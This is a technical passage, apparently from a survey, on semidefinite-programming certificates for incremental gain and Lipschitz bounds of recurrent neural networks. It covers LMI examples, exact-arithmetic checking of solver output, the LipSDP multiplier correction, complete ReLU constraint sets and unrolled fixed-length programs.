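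The same P, Λ and γ work for a = −0.5, with (x + w)² in place of (x − w)². In that network the ordinary gain was only 1, and the program correctly returns 2. For any a strictly between −1 and 1, the optimum is

Λ = 1/(1 − |a|),  P = |a|/(1 − |a|),  γ = 1/(1 − |a|).

At a = 0.99 this gives P = 99 and γ = 100. A neuron with a longer memory needs more storage for the same state difference, because that difference will affect many future outputs.

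The program also returns 2 for tanh, which is exact because small changes around a zero state pass through tanh almost unchanged. For the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, a bound of 2 is much too high. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* allows a general upper limit β on the slope by replacing Δv with βΔv in the activation constraint. Setting β = 1/4 for the sigmoid has the same effect as dividing W and U by 4. The bound for a = 0.5 then falls from 2 to (1/4)/(1 − 1/8) = 2/7, or about 0.29, which is also exact.

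### Comparison with the norm of the recurrent matrix

Contraction gave a bound that needs no solver: if ‖W‖ < 1, the incremental gain is at most ‖C‖‖U‖/(1 − ‖W‖). The program always has a solution in this case, and its optimum is never above that value. To prove this, we only have to exhibit one feasible point that attains it. Let

λ = ‖C‖²/(1 − ‖W‖),  Λ = λI,  P = ‖W‖λI,  γ = ‖C‖‖U‖/(1 − ‖W‖),

and write |x|, |w| and |d| for the lengths of Δh_{t−1}, Δh_t and Δu_t. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its norm. Replacing each product in the quadratic form by its largest possible value shows that the form is at most

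−‖W‖λ (|x| − |w|)² − (‖C‖|w| − γ|d|)²,

which is never positive. In the one-neuron network these are the values found above, since there is only one neuron to weigh.

With more neurons, this feasible point uses one weight for all of them and one storage rate for every direction of the state. The program can vary each λ_i and each entry of P separately, so it can often find a tighter bound. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* shows a similar relation in a more general setting, where a small-gain test that summarises a neural network by a single Lipschitz constant is a special case of the full LMI with some of the unknowns fixed. For a simulated spacecraft docking controller that includes a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the full LMI bounded the incremental gain from thrust disturbance to spacecraft state by 1.15, compared with 1.79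 for the best of six small-gain bounds.

### Two neurons with a norm above one

The norm formula gives no bound at all for

```
W  =  |  0.5   2    |
      |  0     0.5  |
```

with U = C = I. The norm of W is about 2.12, since a difference in the second neuron reaches the first one doubled. The growth cannot repeat, though, because the first neuron passes nothing back. Each neuron on its own forgets half of its state at every step, and both eigenvalues of W are 0.5.

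A change of units repairs the formula. Let g_2 = 5h_2, so that the second hidden number is 0.2 times the new variable. The weight from the second neuron to the first drops from 2 to 0.4, and the recurrent matrix becomes

```
|  0.5   0.4  |
|  0     0.5  |
```

with a norm of about 0.74. ReLU is unaffected, because ReLU(5v) = 5 ReLU(v). Any other activation changes its shape but not its range of slopes, so the slope restriction still holds. The price is an input weight of 5 for the second neuron, which raises the norm of U to 5, while the norm of C stays at 1. The formula now gives 5/(1 − 0.74), or about 19.1 without rounding the norm. Other scales don't help: 0.2 is already very close to the best choice for this formula.

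In the original units, the rescaled bound corresponds to P = diag(2.8, 71) and Λ = diag(3.8, 96), where diag lists the diagonal entries. It is therefore one feasible point of the program. The units don't have to be rescaled before solving the program, because unequal entries of P and Λ have the same effect. The optimum is at most 19.1.

A particular run gives a limit from below. If large constant inputs keep both ReLUs active, the differences follow the linear system Δh_t = WΔh_{t−1} + Δu_t. A constant input difference d eventually produces the state difference (I − W)⁻¹d, where

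```
(I − W)⁻¹  =  |  2   8  |
              |  0   2  |
```

The norm of this matrix is 4 + 2√5, or about 8.47. To approach that amplification, we change the two inputs in the ratio 0.236 to 1 and keep the change constant. The optimum of the program lies between 8.47 and 19.1.

In this example we can close the gap because all entries of W are nonnegative. No activation enlarges a change, so |Δh_t| ≤ W|Δh_{t−1}| + |Δu_t| entry by entry. The differences in the ReLU network therefore cannot exceed those in the all-active linear network fed with the absolute input changes. *Distributed Control of Positive Systems* (2012) shows that constant signals are the worst case for linear systems with nonnegative matrices. The gain of the linear network is therefore exactly 8.47, and the incremental gain of the ReLU network is the same.

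The same work also explains why the program finds this value. It proves that a diagonal P is enough to establish the gain of such a linear system. With a diagonal P and C = I, we can set Λ = P + I, which is diagonal too. Completing the square then gives

Δhᵀ(P + I)Δh + 2Δhᵀ Λ (Δv − Δh) = ΔvᵀΛΔv − (Δv − Δh)ᵀ Λ (Δv − Δh) ≤ ΔvᵀΛΔv.

The right-hand side is the value that the storage and output terms would have if every activation's output changed by as much as its input. Any diagonal P that works for the linear network therefore works for the ReLU network with the same γ. Here P = diag(1, 17 + 8√5) attains the optimum γ = 4 + 2√5. The hand-derived bound of 19.1 came from the same LMI but was more than twice as high because it used the same ratio between the entries of P and Λ for both neurons.

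The argument requires nonnegative weights. If the weights have mixed signs, the run with every unit active may not be the worst case, and the program's optimum can exceed the true gain.

### Contraction from a strict inequality

A gain bound only needs the matrix to be negative semidefinite. If it is negative definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are strictly below zero, the same P and Λ also prove contraction. Negative eigenvalues leave some room, so for a small enough ε > 0 the LMI still holds after we add εP to its top left block. For two runs with the same input, this stronger inequality gives

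V(Δh_t) ≤ (1 − ε) V(Δh_{t−1}).

The storage shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. Strictness also makes P positive definite, so V lies between two positive multiples of ‖Δh‖², and the hidden states converge exponentially. In the definition of contraction, α is √(1 − ε), and K is the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

At γ² = 4, the matrix for the one-neuron example has a zero eigenvalue, in the direction x = w = 2d. Any larger γ² makes it negative definite with the same P and Λ. The largest possible ε is then 1/2, so the proof guarantees that |Δh| is multiplied by at most 0.71 at each step. The real factor is at most 0.5. In the two-neuron example, P = diag(1, 35) and Λ = diag(2, 36) guarantee only ‖Δh_t‖ ≤ 5.9 × 0.91ᵗ × ‖Δh_0‖, although both eigenvalues of W are 0.5. The solver picks P and Λ to make γ small, and the convergence rate is a by-product. Minimising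 1 − ε instead would give a different P and Λ.

The strict LMI has a solution for some finite γ exactly when its upper left block, which excludes the row and column for the input, has one. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use this to test stability without computing a gain. The output weights do not affect whether a solution exists either, because multiplying P and Λ by a large enough number offsets any CᵀC. So only W determines whether the strict program has a solution. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* uses this to show that its contracting models all have finite incremental gain. U and C affect the size of the bound.

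### Checking the solver's answer

An SDP solver works in floating-point arithmetic and stops after finitely many iterations, so its answer satisfies the conditions only up to a small tolerance. This is a problem for a proof because minimising γ² pushes the solution to the edge of the feasible set. At the optimum the matrix usually has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, as it did in both examples, and a tiny error can make it positive, violating the matrix inequality.

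For the two-neuron network, the true squared gain is 36 + 16√5, which is about 71.777. If we keep the optimal P and Λ but lower γ² to 71.77, the largest eigenvalue rises from 0 to about 0.00005. A solver that tolerates violations of this size would report success even though the bound is false. The error in γ is negligible here, but the solver's report does not prove that it always is. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) makes the general point that solver tolerances alone do not guarantee that a valid solution exists near the computed one.

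Proving the solver's code correct does not remove the problem. In *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming*, Hart (2026) wrote an SDP solver in Rust and had the AI model Claude produce a machine-checked proof that, whenever the solver stops because it has met its accuracy standard, its answer violates the optimality conditions only slightly. Small violations are therefore still possible, and the proof treats floating-point operations as exact.

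Hart contrasts this with validating each answer in a separate, trusted program. Validation doesn't show whether the solver will work next time, but that does not matter for a gain bound. The certificate consists of P, Λ and γ². If a sound checker confirms that these satisfy the LMI, the bound holds even if the solver that found them is unreliable.

*Nonexistence of strongly regular graphs via multipoint spherical semidefinite bounds* (2026) follows this approach in graph theory. It uses the solver only to find candidate matrices. It then reads every decimal as an exact fraction and tests the inequalities in exact arithmetic with an LDLᵀ factorisation, a form of Gaussian elimination for symmetric matrices. If every pivot (diagonal entry of D) is positive, the matrix is positive definite. For a gain bound, we would apply this test to the negative of the LMI matrix, using the trained weights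 as stored, since floating-point numbers are exact fractions too.

For the two-neuron network the whole check fits on paper. A solver would return values near P = diag(1, 34.89), Λ = diag(2, 35.89) and γ² = 71.78. We round these up to P = diag(1, 35), Λ = diag(2, 36) and γ² = 72. Eliminating Δh_{t−1} and Δu_t from the negated matrix gives the positive pivots 1, 35, 72 and 72, and leaves a 2-by-2 matrix. After we divide its rows and columns by the entries of Λ, it is

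```
  1     |  307   −72  |
 ----   |             |
 2520   |  −72    17  |
```

The matrix is positive definite because its top left entry is positive and the determinant of its integer part is 307 × 17 − 72² = 35. This proves that the incremental gain is at most √72, or about 8.49, compared with a true value of 8.47. Because the inequality is strict, it also proves contraction.

Rounding worked because moving γ² from 71.78 to 72 created a margin. In larger problems we can create one in advance by requiring all eigenvalues to lie below −ε instead of 0. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* describes this padding, along with a faster alternative to fractions, a floating-point test of positive definiteness with a rigorous bound on its rounding error. In the polynomial problems it studies, the unknowns must also satisfy exact equations, so a rounded solution has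 to be projected back onto them. The gain program has only one matrix inequality and no equations, so any rounding smaller than the margin is safe. If the check still fails, we can often repair the solution by keeping P and Λ and raising γ² until the whole matrix passes. This works as long as the upper left part of the matrix is negative definite.

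## Which activation constraints hold for pairs of runs

The program in the previous section uses one fact about each activation, the slope restriction. If another quadratic inequality holds for all the changes that two runs can produce, we can add it to the program with its own nonnegative weight. Setting that weight to zero gives back the old program, so the bound cannot get worse, and it often gets smaller.

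Control theorists have collected many inequalities for activation functions since the 1960s, mostly for a single run. Many of them fail for the difference between two runs, and a solver cannot detect this. If we add a false inequality, the solver returns a smaller number that may not be an upper bound on the incremental gain.

### Two neurons on one curve

The neurons of a network usually share one activation function. In a single run, the points (v₁, w₁) and (v₂, w₂) of two neurons therefore lie on the same curve, and the slope restriction applies to the line between them:

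(v₁ − v₂)(w₁ − w₂) ≥ (w₁ − w₂)².

It is tempting to put a Δ in front of every letter:

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)(Δw₁ − Δw₂) ≥ (Δw₁ − Δw₂)².

Two ReLU neurons are enough to refute this version.

| | Input, run 1 | Input, run 2 | Δv | Output, run 1 | Output, run 2 | Δw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The left side is (1 − 2)(1 − 0) = −1 and the right side is 1, so the inequality fails. Each run on its own still satisfies the original inequality, with 2 ≥ 1 in run 1 and 0 ≥ 0 in run 2.

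In a single run, the neuron with the larger input never has the smaller output, because the neurons share an activation function that never decreases. This ordering can fail for the changes in input, Δv, and output, Δw, between two runs. Suppose neuron 1 stays where ReLU has slope 1, neuron 2 stays where it has slope 0, and Δv₂ > Δv₁ > 0. Then Δw₁ = Δv₁ and Δw₂ = 0, so neuron 2 has the larger input change but the smaller output change. The points (Δv₁, Δw₁) and (Δv₂, Δw₂) therefore need not lie on a common nondecreasing curve.

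### The correction to LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, made this mistake in LipSDP, their semidefinite program for feedforward networks. Their first lemma allows every multiplier matrix of the form

T = Σᵢ λᵢᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ,

where eᵢ is the i-th unit vector and no λ is negative. The weights λᵢᵢ belong to single neurons, and each λᵢⱼ multiplies the coupled inequality for a pair. Fazlyab and colleagues argued that one can write the slope restriction for any pair of neurons because all of them share the same activation function. That is true of the values in one run, but the lemma concerns differences.

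LipSDP came in three versions, and the one with a weight for every pair of neurons was expected to be the most accurate. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that this version's results almost matched a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In hindsight, this is weak evidence of accuracy, because an invalid constraint also lowers the result.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved the lemma. One of their counterexamples uses two ReLU neurons with Δv = (1.5, 1) and Δw = (0, 1), much like the table above. The other is a tanh network with one input and two hidden neurons, which we can write as

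f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2, this function stays within 0.0843 of cos x, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same input change, so Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0. The coupled inequality then becomes 0 ≥ (Δw₁ − Δw₂)², which would mean the output never changes. With this constraint, LipSDP accepts any positive number as a Lipschitz bound. But the actual output falls from 1.02 at x = 0 to −0.03 at x = π/2.

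Pauli and colleagues repaired the theorem by allowing only diagonal matrices T. For the tanh network, a weight of 1 on each neuron is enough. If x now stands for the input change and w₁ and w₂ for the output changes of the two neurons, then

(w₁ − w₂)² + 2w₁(x − w₁) + 2w₂(x − w₂) = x² − (x − w₁ − w₂)².

The left side is the squared output change plus two terms that the slope restriction makes nonnegative. The right side is at most x². The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1. Its true value is 0.93, and multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a bound of 2.

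Later work has adopted the correction. For example, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states LipSDP with a diagonal T and notes that this differs from the original theorem. The program for recurrent networks in the previous section uses a diagonal multiplier for the same reason.

### One neuron at two times

A recurrent network applies the same activation function at every step. In a single run, the coupled inequality therefore also holds for one neuron at two different times. Zames–Falb multipliers, a standard tool for proving that feedback loops are stable, combine such inequalities across time. They have one weight m_k for each time lag k. According to *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2018), we can set m₀ = 1, and the absolute values of all the weights must then add up to less than 2. The weights at other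 lags must also be zero or negative, unless the activation function is odd. For a single run of finite energy, and an activation that maps 0 to 0, this gives

Σₜ (vₜ − wₜ)(wₜ + Σₖ m_k wₜ₋ₖ) ≥ 0,

where the inner sum runs over all lags except zero.

The two-neuron table gives a counterexample to the incremental version if we read its rows as one neuron at steps t and t + k. If the two runs give this neuron equal inputs at all other steps, then Δv − Δw is nonzero only at step t + k, where it is 2, and Δw is nonzero only at step t, where it is 1. The sum is therefore 2m_k, which is negative whenever m_k is. This works for every lag, positive or negative, so the only Zames–Falb multiplier left for differences between runs of a ReLU network is the memoryless one, which is the ordinary slope restriction. A tanh network has the same problem, because the slope of tanh is close to 1 near zero and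 close to 0 far from it.

Miller (2025), in *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems*, warns that multipliers of this type may produce invalid certificates for incremental gains, citing a 2001 conference paper by Kulkarni and Safonov. Miller instead uses a constraint that holds for the difference between two runs. It limits the absolute change of each output in terms of the absolute changes of the inputs. If all the matrices in the system are nonnegative, this leads to a linear program, which takes much less computation to solve than a semidefinite one. The program bounds gains that measure changes by their sum or maximum instead of their energy. In a population model with five age groups, it bounded the maximum-based incremental gain by 5.07 for a weak nonlinearity, but gave no finite bound when the nonlinearity was two and a half times as strong.

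### Constraints that use the shape of ReLU

ReLU has properties that most slope-restricted functions lack. Its output is never negative, never below its input, and always equal to either zero or the input. Multiplying these conditions together gives further quadratic constraints for a single run, which Vahedi Noori and colleagues used in their bounds on the ordinary gain. None of these constraints carries over unchanged to the difference between two runs.

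| True for ReLU in one run | When it fails for differences |
|---|---|
| wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0 | One output rises while another falls |
| (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0 | Two inactive neurons receive opposite input changes |
| wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0 | The inputs of an active and an inactive neuron both rise |
| wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) = 0 | A neuron switches on, e.g. its input goes from −1 to 2 |

The last one weakens to Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0, which is the slope restriction again.

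The network h_t = ReLU(−0.5 h_{t−1} + u_t) shows how much damage one false constraint can do. Its output is either zero or equal to the activation's input, so

h_t² = −0.5 h_t h_{t−1} + h_t u_t.

In a single run, h_t h_{t−1} is never negative. We can drop that term, and the remaining inequality h_t² ≤ h_t u_t proves that the ordinary gain is at most 1. For two runs, the slope restriction gives

Δh_t² ≤ −0.5 Δh_t Δh_{t−1} + Δh_t Δu_t.

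Dropping the product for this network would give a false proof that the incremental gain is 1, when it is 2. In the two runs tabulated earlier, the output change alternates in sign, so the product is negative at every step after the first and the dropped term is positive.

Most research on ReLU recurrent networks concerns single runs, where these constraints are valid and useful. Richardson, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks*, used them to strengthen two classical tests for the stability of a resting point. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (March 2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, extended them across time. They tested the result on a loop of two ReLU neurons. Each neuron has its own input, and the past outputs of both fade slowly and feed back into both. The loop's output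 is the output of the first neuron.

The table gives their upper bounds on the ordinary gain. N is the number of past steps that the constraints link to the current one. The rows marked "lifted" use the group's earlier method, which treats N + 1 steps as one large step.

| Activation and method | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any slope-restricted function, lifted | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |
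| Any slope-restricted function, linked in time | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| ReLU, lifted | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| ReLU, linked in time | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

The bound falls from 14.22 to 1.136, and the slowest of these calculations took 1.3 seconds on average. The bound cannot fall much further. If the first neuron receives an input of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, the output at that step is also 1, so the true ordinary gain is at least 1.

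None of these figures is a Lipschitz bound. Vahedi Noori and colleagues define the gain for one run from the zero state, and their proofs use constraints that fail for the difference between two runs. Even the constraints behind the 14.22 in the first column fail, because they already couple the two neurons.

The value 1.136 is not a valid bound on the incremental gain. We can choose large inputs that keep both neurons active in both runs, so the difference between the runs passes through a linear loop. A standard frequency calculation gives this loop a gain of about 1.70, reached when the difference between the inputs oscillates with a period of about 17 steps. The incremental gain of the ReLU loop is therefore at least about 1.70. The second row of the table stops improving at 1.698 because the slope-restricted class includes φ(v) = v, which has slope 1 everywhere and produces the same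 linear loop.

If the diagonal-multiplier program has a solution here, it would give a valid incremental bound. That bound could not be below 14.22, because diagonal multipliers are a special case of the multipliers used to obtain 14.22.

### All the constraints that survive

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) determines which quadratic constraints hold for differences when the activation is ReLU. For n neurons, let z be the vector that stacks Δv on top of Δw. Every quadratic constraint then has the form zᵀMz ≥ 0 for some symmetric matrix M with 2n rows, and the task is to find every M for which this inequality holds.

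Suppose we know which neurons are active in each run. An active neuron has v = |v| and w = |v|, and an inactive one has v = −|v| and w = 0. Both Δv and Δw are then linear functions of the 2n absolute values from the two runs, so zᵀMz becomes a quadratic form in these values. Since absolute values are never negative, the matrix of this form only has to be copositive, which means that the form is nonnegative whenever all its variables are. This is a weaker requirement than being positive semidefinite. For example, 2ab is nonnegative whenever a and b are, but it is −2 for a = 1 and b = −1.

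Each of the n neurons can be on or off in each of the two runs, which gives 4ⁿ patterns. That is 16 patterns for two neurons and over a million for ten. Vahedi Noori and colleagues proved that M gives a valid incremental constraint exactly when the matrices for all 4ⁿ patterns are copositive.

Checking even a single copositivity condition is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues note this in *l2 Induced Norm Analysis of Discrete-Time LTI Systems for Nonnegative Input Signals* (2020), which uses copositive matrices to test the stability of ReLU recurrent networks. The usual workaround is to require that the matrix be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. Any such sum is copositive, so the requirement never admits a false constraint, and a semidefinite program can search for the two parts. Every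 copositive matrix with up to four rows is such a sum, which covers the case of two neurons. For more neurons, the requirement may exclude some valid constraints.

The theorem is about ReLU, but its complete set of constraints doesn't depend on ReLU's particular shape, because a ReLU neuron can produce every pair of changes that the slope restriction permits. For example, inputs of 2 and −1 in the two runs give Δv = 3 and Δw = 2. In general, the inputs Δw and Δw − Δv work for every positive Δv, and swapping the two runs covers negative Δv. Any constraint that holds for all ReLU differences therefore also holds for tanh and every other slope-restricted activation. Constraints on differences alone can't reflect the shape of ReLU, so if the complete set gives a smaller bound than diagonal multipliers, the improvement comes from treating several neurons jointly.

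While studying the set, Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a coupled constraint that is valid:

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, so do Δw₁ and Δw₂, and neither term is negative. If the signs differ, the slope restriction gives Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ Δv₁Δv₂, so the left side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂². In the two-neuron table that refuted the earlier inequality, this one becomes 1 ≥ 0. We could replace the factor 2 by 4, because the left side would still be at least (|Δv₁| − |Δv₂|)² when the signs differ. This version implies the published one, which is the average of the version with 4 and the trivial inequality (Δv₁ − Δv₂)² ≥ 0.

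### How much joint constraints can gain

A small network shows what diagonal multipliers miss. Let

f(x) = ReLU(p₁·x) + ReLU(p₂·x),

where x is a point in the plane and p₁ and p₂ are vectors of length 1 at an angle of 120°. If the two activations have slopes s₁ and s₂, the output changes by (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂)·Δx. The vector s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ is longest when both slopes are 0 or 1. Since p₁, p₂ and p₁ + p₂ all have length 1, the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

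The diagonal program returns a larger bound, √(9/8), or about 1.06. By symmetry, both neurons can have the same weight λ. The program then has a solution if λ > 1 and L² is at least 3λ/4 and at least λ²/(4λ − 4). The smallest such L² is 9/8, at λ = 3/2, where the two expressions are equal.

A coupled constraint removes this gap:

4(Δv₁² + Δv₂² + Δv₁Δv₂) ≥ 3(Δw₁ + Δw₂)².

To see that it is valid, fix Δv₁ and Δv₂. The right side is largest when each slope is 0 or 1. The left side minus the right side is then

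- 4(Δv₁² + Δv₂² + Δv₁Δv₂), if both slopes are 0,
- (Δv₁ + 2Δv₂)² or (2Δv₁ + Δv₂)², if one slope is 1,
- (Δv₁ − Δv₂)², if both slopes are 1.

All of these are nonnegative. In this network the left side of the constraint equals 3‖Δx‖², so the constraint is the claim that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The complete set contains this constraint because it contains every quadratic constraint that holds for Δv and Δw.

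Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the complete set on a feedforward ReLU network with three inputs, two hidden layers (one with two neurons, the other with one), and two outputs.

| Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal multipliers | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Diagonal multipliers and the new coupled constraint | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set, relaxed | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |
| Largest ratio in 10 million random input pairs | 1.1817 | – |

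The first three results are upper bounds and the last is a lower bound. The upper bound from the complete set of constraints matches the lower bound to four decimal places. The new coupled constraint did not help in this case.

We can also confirm the value by hand from the published weights. When the neuron in the second hidden layer is active, the network amplifies input changes by a factor of at most 1.1804 if only the first neuron of the first layer is active, 1.1815 if only the second is, and 1.1817 if both are. When that second-layer neuron is inactive, the output doesn't change at all. The exact constant is therefore 1.1817.

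The three factors are nearly equal because the network is almost a scaled copy of the 120° example. The overestimate is also nearly the same, since 1.2528 is 1.060 times the true value and √(9/8) is about 1.061. Vahedi Noori and colleagues describe their example as academic, and it does not show how much a typical trained network would gain. The section "How loose the bounds are" covers other causes of overestimation.

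### Use in recurrent networks

No published work appears to use the complete set to bound the incremental gain of a recurrent network. The paper that introduced the set includes a recurrent example, a loop with four ReLU neurons, but that example uses the single-run constraints to bound the ordinary gain. There, the complete single-run set proved stability up to a feedback strength of about 1.10, compared with 0.70 for a combination of previously known constraints.

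The incremental program would need only a small change. In the inequality behind the LMI, we would replace the term 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw) with zᵀMz and let the solver choose M from the relaxed complete set. The new term is also nonnegative for two actual runs, so the rest of the proof stays the same. The set still includes the diagonal multipliers, so the bound can't get worse.

The bound would get tighter for some recurrent networks. For example, a network with W = 0 has no memory. If the rows of U are p₁ and p₂ and C = (1 1), this network computes the function f from the 120° example at each step. Its incremental gain is 1, but the diagonal program gives a bound of 1.06. A sufficiently small nonzero W changes both numbers only slightly, so the gap persists in some networks with memory.

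Valid coupled constraints can also link the same neuron at two time steps, where Zames–Falb multipliers fail, because the proofs above don't require both activations to be at the same step. Using these constraints would require a program that covers several steps at once, as in the lifted method for single runs. Each neuron would then count once per step, so two neurons over three steps would need 4⁶ = 4,096 copositivity conditions.

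The complete set of constraints is too large to use for networks of realistic size. With 100 neurons, even a single step would require about 10⁶⁰ conditions. Vahedi Noori and colleagues suggest using subsets of the constraints instead. One option is to couple only two neurons at a time, which takes 16 conditions per pair, or 79,200 for 100 neurons. Each condition is on a matrix with four rows, and the relaxation is exact for matrices of that size.

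## Bounds for a fixed length, and the cost of large programs

The program derived so far gives one bound for sequences of every length. Often the length is fixed. For example, a heartbeat classifier may always read 200 samples, and a controller may always forecast 20 steps ahead. For a fixed length N, we can unroll the network, i.e. write its N steps as a feedforward network with N layers that share weights, and optimize a separate multiplier for each step. This can give a smaller bound, but the program grows with N and soon exceeds the memory of an ordinary computer.

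### The unrolled program

Hamelbeck and Schiffer's version, RNN-SDP, bounds the change in the last output when both the inputs and the starting state may change. They stack the inputs u_1, …, u_N and the hidden states h_0, …, h_N into one vector. With m inputs and n neurons, this vector has mN + n(N + 1) entries, and the matrix in the program has the same number of rows.

The slope restriction holds for every neuron at every step, which gives nN inequalities, each with its own nonnegative weight. Let Λ_t be the diagonal matrix of the weights at step t. The program minimises ρ subject to

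‖CΔh_N‖² − ρ (‖Δh_0‖² + ‖Δu_1‖² + … + ‖Δu_N‖²) + 2 Σₜ Δh_tᵀ Λ_t (W Δh_{t−1} + U Δu_t − Δh_t) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δh_0, …, Δh_N and Δu_1, …, Δu_N. As in the fixed-size program, the last sum is nonnegative for two real runs, so √ρ bounds the amplification. There is no storage function, because all N steps appear in the same inequality and nothing has to be carried over from one inequality to the next. For N = 2 the condition is

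```
           Δu_1    Δu_2    Δh_0    Δh_1     Δh_2

Δu_1   |   −ρI      0       0      UᵀΛ_1     0           |
Δu_2   |    0      −ρI      0       0       UᵀΛ_2        |
Δh_0   |    0       0      −ρI     WᵀΛ_1     0           |   ⪯  0
Δh_1   |   Λ_1U     0      Λ_1W    −2Λ_1    WᵀΛ_2        |
Δh_2   |    0      Λ_2U     0      Λ_2W     CᵀC − 2Λ_2   |
```

For 100 neurons, 10 inputs and 100 steps, the matrix has 11,100 rows and the program has 10,001 unknowns. The fixed-size program for the same network has 210 rows and 5,151 unknowns.

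Unrolling also allows different slope limits at different steps. If every input stays within a known range, we can compute a range for each activation's input at each step in turn. A tanh whose input stays between 1 and 2, for example, has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42. Hamelbeck and Schiffer put the lower and upper limits α and β into the constraint (Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0, which becomes the slope restriction when α = 0 and β = 1. They start from the range −1 to 1 for every hidden value, so the computed ranges can only shrink. The fixed-size program could use only the first step's limits, because its limits have to hold at all steps. With these limits, either program's bound covers only inputs within the assumed range.

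### Covering every step

A bound on the last output does not cover the earlier ones. Consider a neuron with a weak input, h_t = φ(0.5 h_{t−1} + 0.1 u_t), whose output is h_t. If the activation passes changes along in full, the largest possible ratio between the change in output t and the combined change in starting state and inputs falls from 0.51 for t = 1 to 0.12 for t = 5, because the effect of the starting state fades. The program for N = 20 returns 0.12, less than a quarter of the ratio for the first output. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore solve N programs, one for each length from 1 to N, and take the largest result.

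If both runs start from the same state, the bound from the longest program also holds for every earlier output. Suppose that some ρ and some weights satisfy the condition for N + 1 steps with Δh_0 = 0. The condition holds for all vectors, so it still holds when we also set Δu_1 and Δh_1 to zero. This leaves the condition for N steps, with the steps renumbered. The bound for N steps is therefore never larger than the bound for N + 1.

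### Comparison with the fixed-size program

To compare the two approaches, we need them to bound the same quantity. We therefore start both runs from the same state and replace ‖CΔh_N‖² in the unrolled condition with the total energy of the N output changes. The unrolled program then bounds the amplification of the whole sequence, as the incremental gain does.

We obtained the fixed-size LMI by adding twice the weighted activation inequality to the dissipation inequality for one step. For any solution P, Λ, γ², the resulting inequality holds for all vectors, not only for those that two runs can produce. We can therefore sum it over t = 1, …, N with arbitrary vectors. The storage terms cancel as before, except for V(Δh_0), which is zero here, and V(Δh_N), which we can drop because it is nonnegative. What remains is the unrolled condition with ρ = γ² and the same Λ at every step. Every solution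 of the fixed-size LMI thus gives a solution of the unrolled program, which can also vary the weights from step to step, so the unrolled bound is never larger.

The same solution also satisfies the condition for the last output alone, because ‖CΔh_N‖² is at most the energy of all output changes.

For short sequences the two bounds can differ greatly. In the one-neuron network with a = 0.99, the fixed-size bound is 100, while the unrolled program for ten steps returns 6.4 for the whole output sequence and 3.0 for the last output. With a = 1 the fixed-size program has no solution. An unrolled program has a solution for every network, because a finite number of steps can amplify a change only by a finite factor, and such a factor can be proved by choosing large enough weights. Hamelbeck and Schiffer write that their method must be combined with training for stability. Stability keeps the bounds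 from growing without limit as N increases, but it is not needed to get a bound for a fixed N.

### The starting state

Hamelbeck and Schiffer say that earlier incremental-gain methods do not account for the starting state, and they present their treatment of it as an advance. They have in mind model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly estimates the current state, uses a model to predict the next few steps from that estimate, and acts. Each prediction is too short for the effect of an error in the starting state to die out.

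In their criticism, they name *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* and its successor, *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, in which Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) designed a more general model class to satisfy a chosen gain bound. But the general definition in the second paper covers all pairs of starting states and includes an offset d(a, b) for the difference between them. Revay and colleagues write the inequality for a common starting state, where the offset is zero, only when they specialise the definition to a gain bound.

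In the fixed-size program this offset is Δh_0ᵀPΔh_0, the starting value of the storage function. The criticism therefore applies to the reported γ, which leaves out the starting state, but the certificate also bounds the effect of the starting state.

That bound may be loose, because the solver chooses P to make γ small. For the weak-input neuron, the program returns γ = 0.2 and P = 1. If the starting state changes by 1 and the inputs stay the same, the output changes are at most 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so their total energy is at most 1/3, a third of what the certificate allows.

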